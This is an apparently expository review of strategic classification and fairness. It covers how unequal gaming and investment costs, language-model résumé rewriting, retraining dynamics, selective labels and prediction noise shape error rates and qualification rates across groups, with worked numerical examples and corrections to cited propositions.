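Björkegren and colleagues simulated the effect of misestimating gaming costs. Their decision rule had an average squared error of 1.9 when it used the true costs. The error rose to 10.8 when the rule used doubled costs and left out how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another. A standard rule that did not account for gaming had an error of almost 4,000. A rough estimate of costs was far better than none in this simulation, but it used invented data and did not compare groups.

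Other researchers design rules for institutions that are unsure of the costs of gaming. Podimata describes a method by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) that minimises the worst-case error over a range of possible costs, though it assumes that the true cost is the same for everyone. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) allows costs to depend on the published rule, for instance when giving more weight to extracurricular activities makes SAT scores slightly easier to game. Accounting for this dependence made the classifier more accurate in the paper's numerical tests.

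Not knowing in advance who is qualified is less of a problem, because Hu and colleagues write that their overall results still hold when the institution learns this from samples.

### If people respond imperfectly

Hu and colleagues also assume that people game exactly as much as they need to. A qualified member of A who starts at 0.55 and faces a threshold of 0.68 can easily raise her score that far. But if she misjudges the rule and stops at 0.66, the institution rejects her, an error that the theorem rules out.

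Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model people who misjudge how much each feature counts. Some stop short of the threshold, some do more than they need, and others do not try because they wrongly think they will fail. These mistakes can help the institution, because people who misread a rule are worse at gaming it, but they can also hurt it if the people who fall short are mostly qualified. In their user study, participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger when there were more features or the weights were more unequal.

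In Björkegren and colleagues' experiment in Kenya, people also seemed to respond imperfectly. Participants were offered money if an app classified them as high earners, who tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. Those who did not know the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. Those who saw the rule increased their calls by about 12 a week and cut their texts by about 16, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out no change.

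If one group understands the rule less well, its members will fall short more often, which would add to the errors against them. Real data are unlikely to match the theorem's division, with only wrongful acceptances in A and only wrongful rejections in B. An auditor should expect both kinds of error in both groups, in different proportions.

### Unequal access to language models

The pattern can arise even when the rule is unpublished and responses are imprecise. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) studies job applicants who use language models to rewrite their résumés. Applicants do not know the employer's rule, rewriting costs them nothing, and its effect on their score is partly random. The two groups start with equally good résumés, but one has access to a better model. Each applicant submits whichever version would score higher.

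The employer in this model accepts as many qualified people as it can without accepting anyone unqualified. Cohen and colleagues prove that the group with the weaker language model has a true positive rate no higher than the other group's. This matches Hu and colleagues' model at A's perfect threshold. When an employer allows no wrongful acceptances, its only errors are wrongful rejections, and these fall more heavily on the group that is worse at gaming.

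Cohen and colleagues also had language models rewrite technology résumés, which they scored with an open-source program that rates how well a résumé fits a job. For each of two jobs, they compared 50 résumés from people in the matching occupation with 50 from people in other occupations. For a product manager job, rewriting by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 raised the scores of unqualified résumés until they were indistinguishable from those of qualified résumés that had not been rewritten. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo made no significant difference on average. These models are now old, and the gap between free and paid ones may have changed. The experiment shows that gaming ability can depend on which tool a person can afford, but it did not measure which groups use which tools.

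### If neither group is always better at gaming

Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires the better language model to have the advantage on every résumé, and Hu and colleagues require every increase to cost members of A no more than members of B. But real groups may each have their own advantages. In the example with tests and essays, suppose a unit of essay score cost members of B only 1.6. They could then gain 0.25 at a cost of 1, more than the 0.20 that members of A gain through the test. B's perfect threshold would be 0.75 and A's 0.70, so members of B would be the ones wrongly accepted, even though test preparation would still cost them four times as much as it costs members of A.

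Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, drop the assumption that one group always has lower costs. Each group has its own cost function, which the institution knows, and the institution learns who is qualified from a sample. If costs are separable within each group, any rule can be described by one threshold per group, the lowest point on that group's cost scale from which a person can get in. The institution can search over these thresholds for the rule with the lowest error rate in the worst-off group. The search is fast for a few groups, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of groups. The model's assumptions do not determine in advance which group the errors will favour.

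Costs also vary within groups. In the Kenyan experiment, gaming ability differed widely between individuals but only slightly between people with and without good technical skills. If groups overlap this much, some members of A will have high costs and some members of B will have low ones. A qualified member of A whose costs are as high as those of a qualified member of B faces the same risk of wrongful rejection. The group with more high-cost members will still suffer more of these errors, but group membership will be a poor predictor of which individuals have high costs.

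### If preparation makes people more qualified

The errors in A are errors only because gaming raises people's scores without making them more qualified. If every point an applicant gained reflected real learning, the institution could publish the true threshold of 0.5 and make no errors. With the first example's costs of 4 and 10, members of A who start at 0.25 or above would reach 0.5 and become qualified, while members of B would have to start at 0.40 or above. If starting scores were evenly spread, 75% of A and 60% of B would end up qualified. The unequal costs would therefore still lead to unequal admission rates, even with no errors in either group.

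Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some gaming improves people, but warn that such cases may be even more troubling because the resulting inequalities can seem justified. Most work on unequal costs has still been limited to pure gaming, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes.

When people change their real behaviour in response to the rule, the outcome also depends on the institution's objective. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) identifies a class of objectives under which an institution never has reason to lower one group's compliance while raising another's. In Hu and colleagues' model, by contrast, people can respond only by gaming, so the institution makes opposite errors in the two groups however it weighs them.

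## Checking whether one rule fits all groups, and where repeated retraining leads

If people respond to a rule by investing, an auditor needs to know whether any single permitted rule is right for every group. If none is, the auditor also needs to know where repeated response and retraining lead.

### The retraining cycle

In Liu and colleagues' model, a person invests if *w* × (TPR − FPR) exceeds her cost. Each round brings a new batch of people. They do not yet know what features they will have, so they decide whether to invest based on how the current rule treats qualified and unqualified members of their own group.

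The institution then picks its most profitable rule. Suppose it earns *p* for each qualified person it accepts and loses *q* for each unqualified one. If group *g* makes up a share *n*g of applicants and has a qualification rate of πg, the institution's profit per applicant is the sum over groups of

*n*g × [*p* × πg × TPRg − *q* × (1 − πg) × FPRg].

The qualification rates act as weights. The higher a group's rate, the more weight the institution gives to recognising qualified members relative to avoiding false positives.

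The model extends a 1993 model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, in which qualified members of both groups have the same distribution of features. In Liu and colleagues' version, groups that matched in this way would always end up equally qualified under a common rule, because they would face the same costs and the same true and false positive rates. The inequality in most of their results therefore comes from groups showing their qualifications through different features.

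### A perfect common rule

In the realisable case, no rule earns the institution more than the perfect common one, so the institution will choose it as long as each group has some qualified and some unqualified members. The expected gain from qualifying is then the full reward *w* in every group, and each group reaches a qualification rate of G(*w*). This is the highest rate any rule can produce, because TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1. If *w* is 0.6 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every group reaches 60% after one round of retraining and stays there.

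The exception is a population in which nobody is qualified. The institution then loses nothing by rejecting everyone, and if it rejects them all, nobody has a reason to invest.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for a nearly perfect rule, one with a true positive rate of at least 1 − ε and a false positive rate of at most ε. The bound covers a single group and an institution for which *p* and *q* are equal. If the qualification rate starts between *s* and 1 − *s*, it settles at no less than

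G(*w* × (1 − ε/*s*)).

The theorem also requires G(*w*) to be at most 1 − *s* and to exceed *s* by a margin that grows with ε. With the same reward and costs as before, an ε of 0.02 and an *s* of 0.2, at least 54% of the group ends up qualified, against a maximum of 60%. Since the qualified share is between 54% and 60% from the second round onwards, applying the theorem again with an *s* of 0.4 raises the guaranteed minimum to 57%.

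The starting rate matters because the institution will use the nearly perfect rule only if enough people are qualified to make it worthwhile. Suppose only 2% of the group are qualified. Accepting 98% of them and 2% of everyone else brings in as many unqualified people as qualified ones, so the institution earns nothing and might as well reject everybody.

The same reasoning extends to several groups, but its guarantee is weaker for small ones. The institution weighs errors by group size, so for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, ε becomes 10ε. If that group starts at 50% and the common rule errs on 2% of people in every group, the guaranteed rate is 36% after one round, 27% after two and 15% after three, with no guarantee after that. The group might still do well, but an auditor could not infer this from the low error rate.

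### Checking the rule on real decisions

Liu and colleagues point out that an institution can check from data whether a nearly perfect rule exists. It can search its hypothesis class for the rule with the fewest errors on all groups together, then check the error rate in each group. If a group's error rate is high, the institution can search again using only that group's data. A much lower error rate would suggest that a good rule exists for that group but doesn't suit the others.

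The check requires knowing which rejected people were qualified, and the institution usually never finds out. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equality between groups among accepted people does not imply equality in the whole population. The true positive rate is the extreme case. If it is measured only among accepted people, it is 100% in every group, however many qualified people the institution rejected, because everyone counted has been accepted.

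An institution can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in those predictions can distort its comparison of groups, even if the model is equally wrong about each. Suppose a lender rejects 20% of group A and 60% of group B, and its model overstates the repayment rate of rejected people by ten percentage points in both groups. By Valdrighi and colleagues' formula, this adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to A's estimated qualification rate and 0.6 × 10 = 6 points to B's, because the lender relies on predictions for more of B. If A's true rate is ten points higher, the lender will estimate a gap of only six.

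In theory, a lender could solve the problem of missing outcomes by approving, say, a random 2% of the people it would otherwise refuse and counting each of them fifty times when estimating error rates. Liu and colleagues mention this method but say that the problem remains large in practice. Their theorems assume that the institution knows every rate exactly.

### Two true thresholds on one score

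When each group has a perfect rule but the rules differ, retraining can settle on a rule that suits one group and leaves the other with a low qualification rate. Liu and colleagues show this first for a university that uses a single score between 0 and 1.

Suppose members of B are qualified if they score above 0.4 and members of A if they score above 0.7. An applicant from B who invests is equally likely to get any score between 0.4 and 1, and one who does not is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 0.4. The same holds in A with 0.7 as the dividing line. The reward *w* is 0.6, and the costs of investing are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. Liu and colleagues also assume that *p* times B's share of applicants equals *q* times A's share. This is true if, for example, the groups are the same size and a false positive loses as much as a true positive gains.

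Between 0.4 and 0.7, every applicant from B is qualified and every applicant from A is unqualified. Lowering the published threshold through this range therefore adds qualified members of B and unqualified members of A. The qualified members of B are spread over a range of 0.6 and the unqualified members of A over a range of 0.7, so the university gains from lowering its threshold if

πB/0.6 > (1 − πA)/0.7.

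Because the scores are spread evenly, the comparison has the same result at every point between the two true thresholds. The university therefore sets its threshold at either 0.4 or 0.7, unless the two sides of the comparison are exactly equal.

With a threshold of 0.4, the rule classifies everyone in B correctly, and 60% of B invest. It also accepts 3/7 of A's unqualified members, which lowers the expected gain from qualifying in A to 0.6 × 4/7, so only 34% of A invest. With a threshold of 0.7, the rule classifies everyone in A correctly, and 60% of A invest, but it rejects half of B's qualified members, so only 30% of B invest.

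The university has no reason to change its threshold in either of these outcomes. At 0.4, the left side of the inequality is 1.00 and the right side is 0.94, so the university keeps the low threshold. At 0.7, the left side is 0.50 and the right side is 0.57, so the university keeps the high one. The table adds the balanced outcome and shows the university's profit per applicant if the groups are the same size and *p* and *q* are both 1.

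| Published threshold | B's qualification rate | A's qualification rate | Profit per applicant | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60% | 34% | 0.331 | yes |
| 0.54 | 46% | 46% | 0.346 | no |
| 0.70 | 30% | 60% | 0.375 | yes |

At the balanced outcome, all thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7 are equally good for the university, but only a threshold of about 0.54 keeps both groups at 46%. Any small disturbance breaks the tie. If both groups start at 47%, the university chooses 0.4, and B reaches 60% while A falls to 34%. If both start at 45%, it chooses 0.7, and A reaches 60% while B falls to 30%. Sampling error in the university's data could easily be larger than these one-point shifts from 46%.

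The groups can start at different rates. Rearranging the inequality shows that the university chooses 0.4 whenever 0.7πB + 0.6πA is above 0.6. A higher starting rate in *either* group therefore moves the university towards choosing 0.4, the threshold that suits B. Suppose B starts at 40%. If A starts at 50%, the university chooses 0.7 and A rises to 60%. If A starts at 60%, it has so few unqualified members that the university chooses 0.4 instead, and A drops to 34%.

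The university can also get stuck in the less profitable outcome. Its profit is higher with a threshold of 0.7, but at 0.4 it sees only that raising the threshold would turn away qualified members of B. It does not foresee that more members of A would then invest.

### What it means for an outcome to favour a group

Liu and colleagues rank outcomes for each group by its qualification rate, so they count the threshold of 0.4 as bad for A. But members of A invest less at that threshold because many get in without investing. The university accepts 62% of A at 0.4 and 60% at 0.7. Members of A gain an average of 0.32 net of investment costs at the lower threshold and only 0.18 at the higher one. Measured by average net gain, both groups do better at the lower threshold.

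A low qualification rate can still be bad for A. Students who are not ready for university may drop out with debts, and being qualified may help people in ways unrelated to this university. The model leaves out these effects because it gives everyone the same reward for acceptance. An auditor should report which kind of error is keeping a group's qualification rate low, because wrongful rejections harm people more clearly than wrongful acceptances do.

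### When both outcomes are possible

The university's best responses also show how large the reward must be for both outcomes to be stable. At 0.4, a share *w* of B and a share 4*w*/7 of A are qualified. The university keeps this threshold if

*w*/0.6 > (1 − 4*w*/7)/0.7, which means that *w* > 0.575.

At 0.7, a share *w*/2 of B and a share *w* of A are qualified. The university keeps this threshold if

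(*w*/2)/0.6 < (1 − *w*)/0.7, which means that *w* < 0.632.

Both outcomes are stable if *w* is between about 0.575 and 0.632. Below this range, only the outcome that suits A is stable, because too few people are qualified to make the low threshold worthwhile. Above it, only the outcome that suits B is stable.

Proposition 4.1 in Liu and colleagues' preprint gives the endpoints of this range in the wrong order. Its formula for the lower endpoint comes to 0.632 here and its formula for the upper endpoint comes to 0.575, so no reward could satisfy both bounds. The version published in 2020 has the same mistake, but the proof in the preprint's appendix gives the endpoints in the right order.

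The range of group sizes is narrow too. With *w* at 0.6 and *p* equal to *q*, both outcomes are stable only if A is at most about 6.5% larger than B and B is at most about 14% larger than A. If A exceeds its limit, the university always ends up at 0.7, and if B exceeds its limit, the university always ends up at 0.4. In this example, starting rates decide the outcome only when the groups are closely matched, but the qualification rates end up unequal either way.

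### When retraining goes back and forth

With other true thresholds, both outcomes may be unstable. Suppose members of B are qualified above 0.2 and members of A above 0.5, and the reward is 0.8. If the university publishes 0.2, 80% of B but only 32% of A invest. This leaves so many members of A unqualified that the university raises its threshold to 0.5. Then 80% of A and 50% of B invest. Few unqualified members of A are now left to exclude, so the university returns to 0.2, and the cycle repeats.

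A low threshold has two opposing effects on the next round. It encourages B to invest, which gives the university a reason to keep the threshold low, and it discourages A from investing, which gives the university a reason to raise it. The first effect is stronger in the earlier example, and the second is stronger here. For evenly spread scores and costs, the first is stronger if the two true thresholds add up to more than 1, as 0.4 and 0.7 do in the earlier example. The proofs in Liu and colleagues' appendix assume this condition, but Proposition 4.1 omits it. As printed, the proposition would apply to this example and imply two stable outcomes, but there are none.

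### Groups that mirror each other

In the one-score case, one group has a higher true threshold, which matters to the university. Liu and colleagues' second case removes this difference. The institution observes many features, and neither group has a built-in advantage.

Suppose a university uses test and essay scores, each measured from the average. Members of group A are qualified if their test score is above average, and members of group B are qualified if the sum of their two scores is above average. The scores follow a normal distribution that looks the same in every direction. The university accepts people whose weighted total is positive, and it can choose the weights but not the threshold.

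Each rule corresponds to a direction in the space of features, and its errors on a group depend on the angle between that direction and the direction of the group's perfect rule. The perfect rules for A and B are 45 degrees apart, so each misjudges 45/180, or a quarter, of the other group's qualified members and a quarter of its unqualified members. A rule halfway between them, in which the essay counts about 0.4 times as much as the test, misjudges an eighth of each group.

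With a reward of 0.6 and evenly spread costs, A's perfect rule leads to qualification rates of 60% in A and 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 30% in B. B's perfect rule swaps these two rates, and the halfway rule gives 45% in both groups.

The university's choice depends on what errors in each group cost it. If it misjudges a given fraction of a group with qualification rate π, it loses in proportion to

*p* × π + *q* × (1 − π).

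If the university gains more from a true positive than it loses from a false positive, errors reduce its payoff more in the group with more qualified members. Suppose *p* is 2 and *q* is 1, the groups are the same size, and A starts at 46% and B at 45%. The weights are 1.46 for A and 1.45 for B, so the university adopts A's perfect rule. A then rises to 60% and B falls to 30%, which moves the weights to 1.60 and 1.30 and gives the university more reason to keep that rule. If B had started one point ahead instead, its qualification rate would have ended up twice A's.

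The halfway rule is an equilibrium only if the two rates are exactly equal. Liu and colleagues show that the university earns more at either unequal outcome, so it has no reason to maintain this equilibrium.

If a false positive harms the university more than a true positive benefits it, the university fits its rule to the group with *fewer* qualified members, because that group has more people to reject. That group then becomes the more qualified one, so the university switches to the other group's rule. The rates alternate between 60% and 30% indefinitely. Lenders may well be in this position, since they can lose the money they lent on a default but earn only interest on a repaid loan. But most lenders can also raise their thresholds, which the model does not allow.

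If *p* and *q* are equal, the university does equally well with any rule from A's to B's, whatever the qualification rates, so the outcome depends on how it breaks ties.

Stability is therefore not evidence that an outcome is fair. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in performative prediction more generally, repeated retraining can settle on solutions that are much less accurate for some groups than for others.

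### When investment costs one group more

So far, the two groups have faced the same costs to become qualified. Liu and colleagues' Proposition 4.5 gives mirrored groups unequal costs and shows that a large enough difference removes the outcome that suits the high-cost group.

Suppose B is the high-cost group. The proposition applies if

GB(*w*) < GA(*w* × (1 − 2*a*)),

where *a* is the angle between the groups' perfect rules as a fraction of 180 degrees. The left side is B's qualification rate under B's own perfect rule. The right side is A's rate under that same rule. The condition therefore means that B would be less qualified than A even if the university used the rule that suits B best.

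Suppose, in the example, that investing costs a member of B 2.5 times as much as it costs a member of A. Under B's perfect rule, 24% of B and 30% of A would invest. The university gains more from a true positive than it loses from a false positive, so it switches to A's perfect rule. A's investment rate then rises to 60%, while B's falls to 12%.

Neither disadvantage alone would reduce B's rate this far. Under A's rule with equal costs, 30% of B would invest, and under B's own rule with the higher costs, 24% would. With equal costs there was also a stable outcome that favoured B, but the higher costs remove it.

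The change happens once investment costs B twice as much as it costs A. If it cost B only 1.5 times as much, B's rule would lead to rates of 40% in B and 30% in A, and the university would keep it. A subsidy that lowers B's cost of investment can therefore restore this outcome, although the university might stay with A's rule unless something else made it switch.

The proof of Proposition 4.5 assumes that the gain from a true positive exceeds the loss from a false positive, a condition missing from the proposition. If the loss is larger, the same difference in costs has the opposite effect. The university fits its rule to the less qualified group, which is now always B, so it settles on B's perfect rule, with rates of 24% in B and 30% in A. The gap shrinks from 48 points to 6, mostly because A's rate is much lower.

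Higher costs also have a different effect in the one-score case. The true thresholds are again 0.4 for B and 0.7 for A, and the reward is 0.6. If B's costs double, only the published threshold of 0.7 remains stable, and the rates are 60% in A and 15% in B. This agrees with the proposition, since the rule suits the low-cost group. If A's costs double instead, 0.7 is again the only stable threshold, but it now suits the high-cost group, and the rate is 30% in both groups. More members of A are unqualified, so the university has more reason to keep the threshold high.

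An auditor therefore cannot tell which group the retrained rule will suit just from knowing that investment costs one group more. She also needs to know how much the institution loses from each kind of error, and whether the groups differ in how strict a rule they need or in which features matter.

### Slower change and other responses

In Liu and colleagues' model, the whole population changes every round. If only a tenth of each group is replaced each round, the unequal outcomes in these examples remain, and each starting point leads to the same outcome as before, but the groups take longer to reach it.

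The cycles, by contrast, nearly disappear. In the example with true thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, the university still switches between the two thresholds, but the groups change too slowly to keep up with the switches. Both qualification rates settle into a range of about 59% to 63%, instead of jumping between 32% and 80% in A and between 50% and 80% in B. Large swings are therefore most likely where everyone facing each new rule has had time to respond to it.

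The speed of retraining can matter more when the institution also adjusts gradually. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) uses a model from evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread if they do well. The speed at which institutions adapt changes which starting points lead to each end state, but not the possible end states or their stability. In the baseline scenario, the share of starting points that lead to an end state where institutions are unprotected against gaming rises from 30% to 52% when institutions adapt five times as fast. Faster retraining is therefore not always a safeguard, even for the institution.

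People may also respond without weighing the reward against the cost. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu et al., 2020) models a person's next qualification as depending on her current one and on the decision she receives. Acceptance may make her less motivated, or it may give her resources that help her become or stay qualified.

Suppose acceptance makes people more likely to become or stay qualified. Among unqualified people, 50% become qualified after being accepted and 20% after being rejected. Among qualified people, 90% stay qualified after being accepted and 60% after being rejected. Under a rule that makes no mistakes, the qualification rate settles at 67%. If the institution also accepts 40% of unqualified people, the rate settles at 76%, and if it instead rejects 40% of qualified people, the rate settles at 48%.

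Wrongful rejections lower the qualification rate here, as they do in Liu and colleagues' model, but wrongful acceptances now raise it. So the prediction that a lenient rule will hold a group back is less certain than the prediction that wrongful rejections will. To judge the first prediction, an auditor would have to find out whether unqualified people who are accepted tend to become qualified afterwards. For example, borrowers who were poor risks at first might use their loans to build businesses that can repay the next one.

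## Checking whether any rule fits even one group

In the examples so far, each group had a perfect rule, and errors arose because the groups had to share a single rule. If an auditor refits the classifier on one group's data and the error rate stays high, that group may have no perfect rule. Retraining can then keep the group's qualification rate low even if the institution deals only with that group.

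### Why a perfect rule may not exist

One possible reason is that the hypothesis class is too narrow. Suppose borrowers with moderate credit-card use repay, while those with very little or very heavy use default. No single cut-off separates those who repay from those who default, but a rule with two cut-offs does, so widening the class to include such rules solves the problem.

A richer class of rules does not help if the features lose information, as with the two applicants who both scored 65 although only one was ready for university. A second test might separate them.

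Chance is harder to deal with. If a borrower defaults because her employer's factory burns down a year after she takes out the loan, the lender could not have predicted the default from any fact available on the day of the decision.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for such causes by interviewing 40 families whose data had been used in an earlier prediction competition. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 features recorded between birth and age nine. The best algorithm scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. From the interviews, Lundberg and colleagues learned that one girl's father had died after the last features were recorded. Another got to school each morning with the help of an elderly neighbour,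 whom the survey had not asked about. A third had described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, which hid how violent the relationship was.

The interviews did not identify a few extra questions that would have made the predictions much better. Forty families are too few to show how much error each cause produces, but the study suggests that large errors will often remain even after more data is collected.

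### Telling the causes apart

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's error rate into bias, variance and noise in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*. Bias comes from a class of rules or a training method that is too inflexible, and variance comes from having too few cases. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible rule using the same features. It can come from lost information or from chance, which have different remedies.

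| Cause of errors | What reduces them | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Class too narrow | A richer class | Fit a more flexible model to the group and compare errors on new cases |
| Too few cases | More cases from the same group | See how errors fall as the sample grows |
| Features lose information | New or better-measured features | Add features and see whether errors fall |
| Chance | Predicting a different outcome | No conclusive test |

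The test for a narrow class works even if the auditor does not know how much noise there is, because noise is the same for any two models that use the same features. The sample-size test is less conclusive. Errors tend to level off as the sample grows, but the level they approach combines bias and noise, and Chen and colleagues warn that this level is hard to estimate from samples of realistic size.

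The auditor can also try to estimate the noise directly. If 70% of the people with certain features are qualified, the best rule accepts them all and misjudges 30% of them. In general, if a share η of the people with the same features is qualified, the lowest possible error for them is the smaller of η and 1 − η. Averaging this over the group gives the lowest error any rule can achieve. But η is unknown, and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that replacing it with a calibrated score can be badly misleading. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 are qualified. If half the group is qualified, giving everyone 0.5 is calibrated, but it puts the lowest achievable error at 50% even if the features separate qualified from unqualified people perfectly. The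 paper also proves that isotonic calibration gives the right answer with enough data, provided the original scores rank people correctly.

No test can show that the remaining errors are pure chance. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information someone has. Even if ten new features do not help, an eleventh might. Adding features also makes the rule harder to learn, so errors can rise unless the auditor has many more cases. Sometimes it is easier to change the outcome being predicted, for instance from default within two years to default within six months, which leaves less time for unexpected events.

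*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) ran several of these tests on American mortgage applicants, using credit records from a panel of 50 million people. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at separating people who later defaulted from people who did not among minority and low-income applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the difference, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of features, so a narrow class of models was not the main cause. About half of the difference came from the contents of the credit files, such as few past loans or a short history. A lender in this position needs better data about these applicants more than a better algorithm.

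### Why the best rule depends on the qualification rate

A perfect rule is the most profitable one whether 10% or 90% of a group is qualified. But if qualified and unqualified people can have the same features, the best rule depends on what share of the group is qualified.

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for qualified people and on 0 for unqualified people. The institution gains as much from a true positive as it loses from a false positive. It should then accept everyone whose score makes them more likely than not to be qualified. If π is the group's qualification rate, this means accepting scores above

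1 + ½ × ln((1 − π)/π).

The threshold falls from 1.69 when 20% of people are qualified to 0.58 when 70% are, because a mediocre score is more likely to belong to a qualified person when most people are qualified.

The threshold in turn determines the expected gain from qualifying, *w* × (TPR − FPR). Let β(π) be TPR − FPR under the institution's best rule. In this example, β peaks at 0.683 when half the group is qualified. It falls towards zero at both extremes, because the institution rejects almost everyone when hardly anyone is qualified and accepts almost everyone when nearly everyone is. In both cases, becoming qualified makes little difference to a person's chances of being accepted.

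### One group with two stable outcomes

Let the reward *w* be 1. Suppose becoming qualified costs 0.05 for 20% of the group, 0.60 for another 50%, and more than 1 for everyone else. Then 70% of the group invests if the expected gain exceeds 0.60, and only 20% does if the gain is between 0.05 and 0.60.

| Current qualification rate | Published threshold | TPR | FPR | Expected gain | Next qualification rate |
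|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.87 | 55% | 3% | 0.522 | 20% |
| 20% | 1.69 | 62% | 5% | 0.575 | 20% |
| 25% | 1.55 | 67% | 6% | 0.613 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 92% | 28% | 0.641 | 70% |
| 90% | −0.10 | 98% | 54% | 0.443 | 20% |

Qualification rates of 20% and 70% both sustain themselves. The group reaches 70% if it starts between about 23% and 77%. Below that range, the rule rejects too many qualified people for investing to be worthwhile. Above it, the rule accepts so many unqualified people that most of the group doesn't need to invest, and the rate drops to 20%. If fewer than about 0.5% or more than about 99.5% are qualified, even the people with the lowest costs stop investing, and the rate falls to zero and stays there.

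A perfect rule would also lead to a qualification rate of 70%, since the remaining 30% of the group would not invest for a reward of 1. Imperfect scores therefore do not lower the rate in the long run if the group starts in the right range. Otherwise, they leave it at least 50 percentage points lower than a perfect rule would.

An auditor who looked only at accuracy would wrongly prefer the lower rate, because the institution misclassifies 11% of the group there and 14% at the higher rate. If each acceptance gains or loses 1, the institution's profit per applicant is 0.09 at the lower rate and 0.56 at the higher one. But a short-sighted institution at the lower rate, 20%, has no reason to change its threshold.

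### When an equilibrium is stable

Liu and colleagues' Proposition 5.1 gives conditions under which one group has several equilibria. It extends a result by Coate and Loury from single scores to any set of features. The next qualification rate is G(*w* × β(π)), where G is again the distribution of investment costs. The proposition assumes that G and β are continuous, that the institution can accept or reject everyone, and that no features prove a person qualified.

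If everyone is qualified, the institution accepts them all, so β is zero and nobody invests in the next round. If very few are qualified, it rejects them all, with the same result. So the next round's qualification rate is lower than the current one at both ends. If it is higher somewhere in between, the two rates are equal at two or more points, and each of these is an equilibrium with some qualified people.

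Two equilibria need not mean two stable outcomes. Suppose the rate is a small amount δ away from an equilibrium π\*. By the chain rule, its distance from π\* in the next round is approximately

*w* × G′(*w* × β(π\*)) × β′(π\*) × δ.

Here β′ measures how much the rule's ability to tell people apart changes with the qualification rate, and G′ measures how many more people invest when the expected gain rises slightly. The disturbance dies out if

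|*w* × G′(*w* × β(π\*)) × β′(π\*)| < 1.

The printed proposition instead gives the condition G′(*w* × β(π)) < |β′(π)|. This omits a factor of *w* and puts β′ on the wrong side of the inequality, so a rule that reacted more strongly to small changes would make an equilibrium look more secure.

An equilibrium can satisfy the printed stability condition and still be unstable. Suppose the scores and reward stay the same, but costs are spread evenly between 0.262 and 1.262, so that G′ is 1. There is then an equilibrium at a qualification rate of 5%, where β′ is about 3.6. The printed condition holds because 1 is less than 3.6, but disturbances more than triple each round. A rate that starts at 6% rises to about 8% in the next round, and one that starts at 4% falls to about 1%.

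In the two-outcome example, nobody's cost is close to the expected gain at either 20% or 70%, so G′ is zero and a small disturbance disappears after one round. If the jumps in costs were smoothed slightly, there would also be unstable equilibria near 0.5% and 23%, separating starting rates that lead to different outcomes. Liu and colleagues note that a suitable distribution of costs can produce any number of stable equilibria.

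### Lasting gaps between identical groups

If one group can have several stable outcomes, two otherwise identical groups could end up with different qualification rates, but only when each group faces its own rule. Under a common rule, identical groups always end up equally qualified in Liu and colleagues' model, so a lasting gap requires some difference in features or costs.

Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, show that gaps can last without any such difference. (This is Yang Liu, not the Lydia Liu of Liu and colleagues.) Rewards are the same in every group. Qualified people's scores also have the same distribution in every group, as do unqualified people's. The groups differ only in size and in how many members are qualified at the start. A decision-maker, such as a lender, retrains one threshold for everyone.

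People in this model do not calculate whether investing is worthwhile. They copy other members of their own group, favouring choices that are common and seem to pay off. Let *W*₁ be the average success of qualified people and *W*₀ that of unqualified people. If a share *s* of a group is qualified, the next share is

*s* × *W*₁ / (*s* × *W*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *W*₀).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of being qualified, *s*/(1 − *s*), by *W*₁/*W*₀. This factor is the same for both groups because they face the same rule and have the same score distributions, so the ratio between their odds never changes.

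Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified at first. A's odds are 1.5 and B's are about 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. If the groups are equally large and being qualified stops being more successful than being unqualified once half the population is qualified, they can settle at about 65% and 35%. Both choices are then equally successful, so nobody has a reason to switch, and the gap has grown from 30 points to about 30.3. Throughout, the rule has the same true positive rate in both groups, and the same false positive rate.

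This gap is less robust than those in Liu and colleagues' model, because nothing would widen it again if an outside event narrowed it without changing the overall qualification rate. Raab and Liu describe strict isolation between groups as their weakest assumption, and conjecture that even weak exchange would eventually bring equality. A simple calculation supports this conjecture. If 1% of each group in the example copied a random member of the other group each round, the gap would shrink by 2% a round and halve in about 35 rounds.

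Raab and Liu therefore show that gaps can last without built-in differences between groups, but they do not show that such differences are unimportant. Blattner and Nelson's results are evidence that features differ between groups in at least one large market, although their study did not examine whether noisier scores discourage people from becoming creditworthy. The two explanations can also overlap, because unequal starting points can produce the differences in features that later sustain a gap. Blattner and Nelson point out, for example, that people who cannot get credit now have less informative credit files later.

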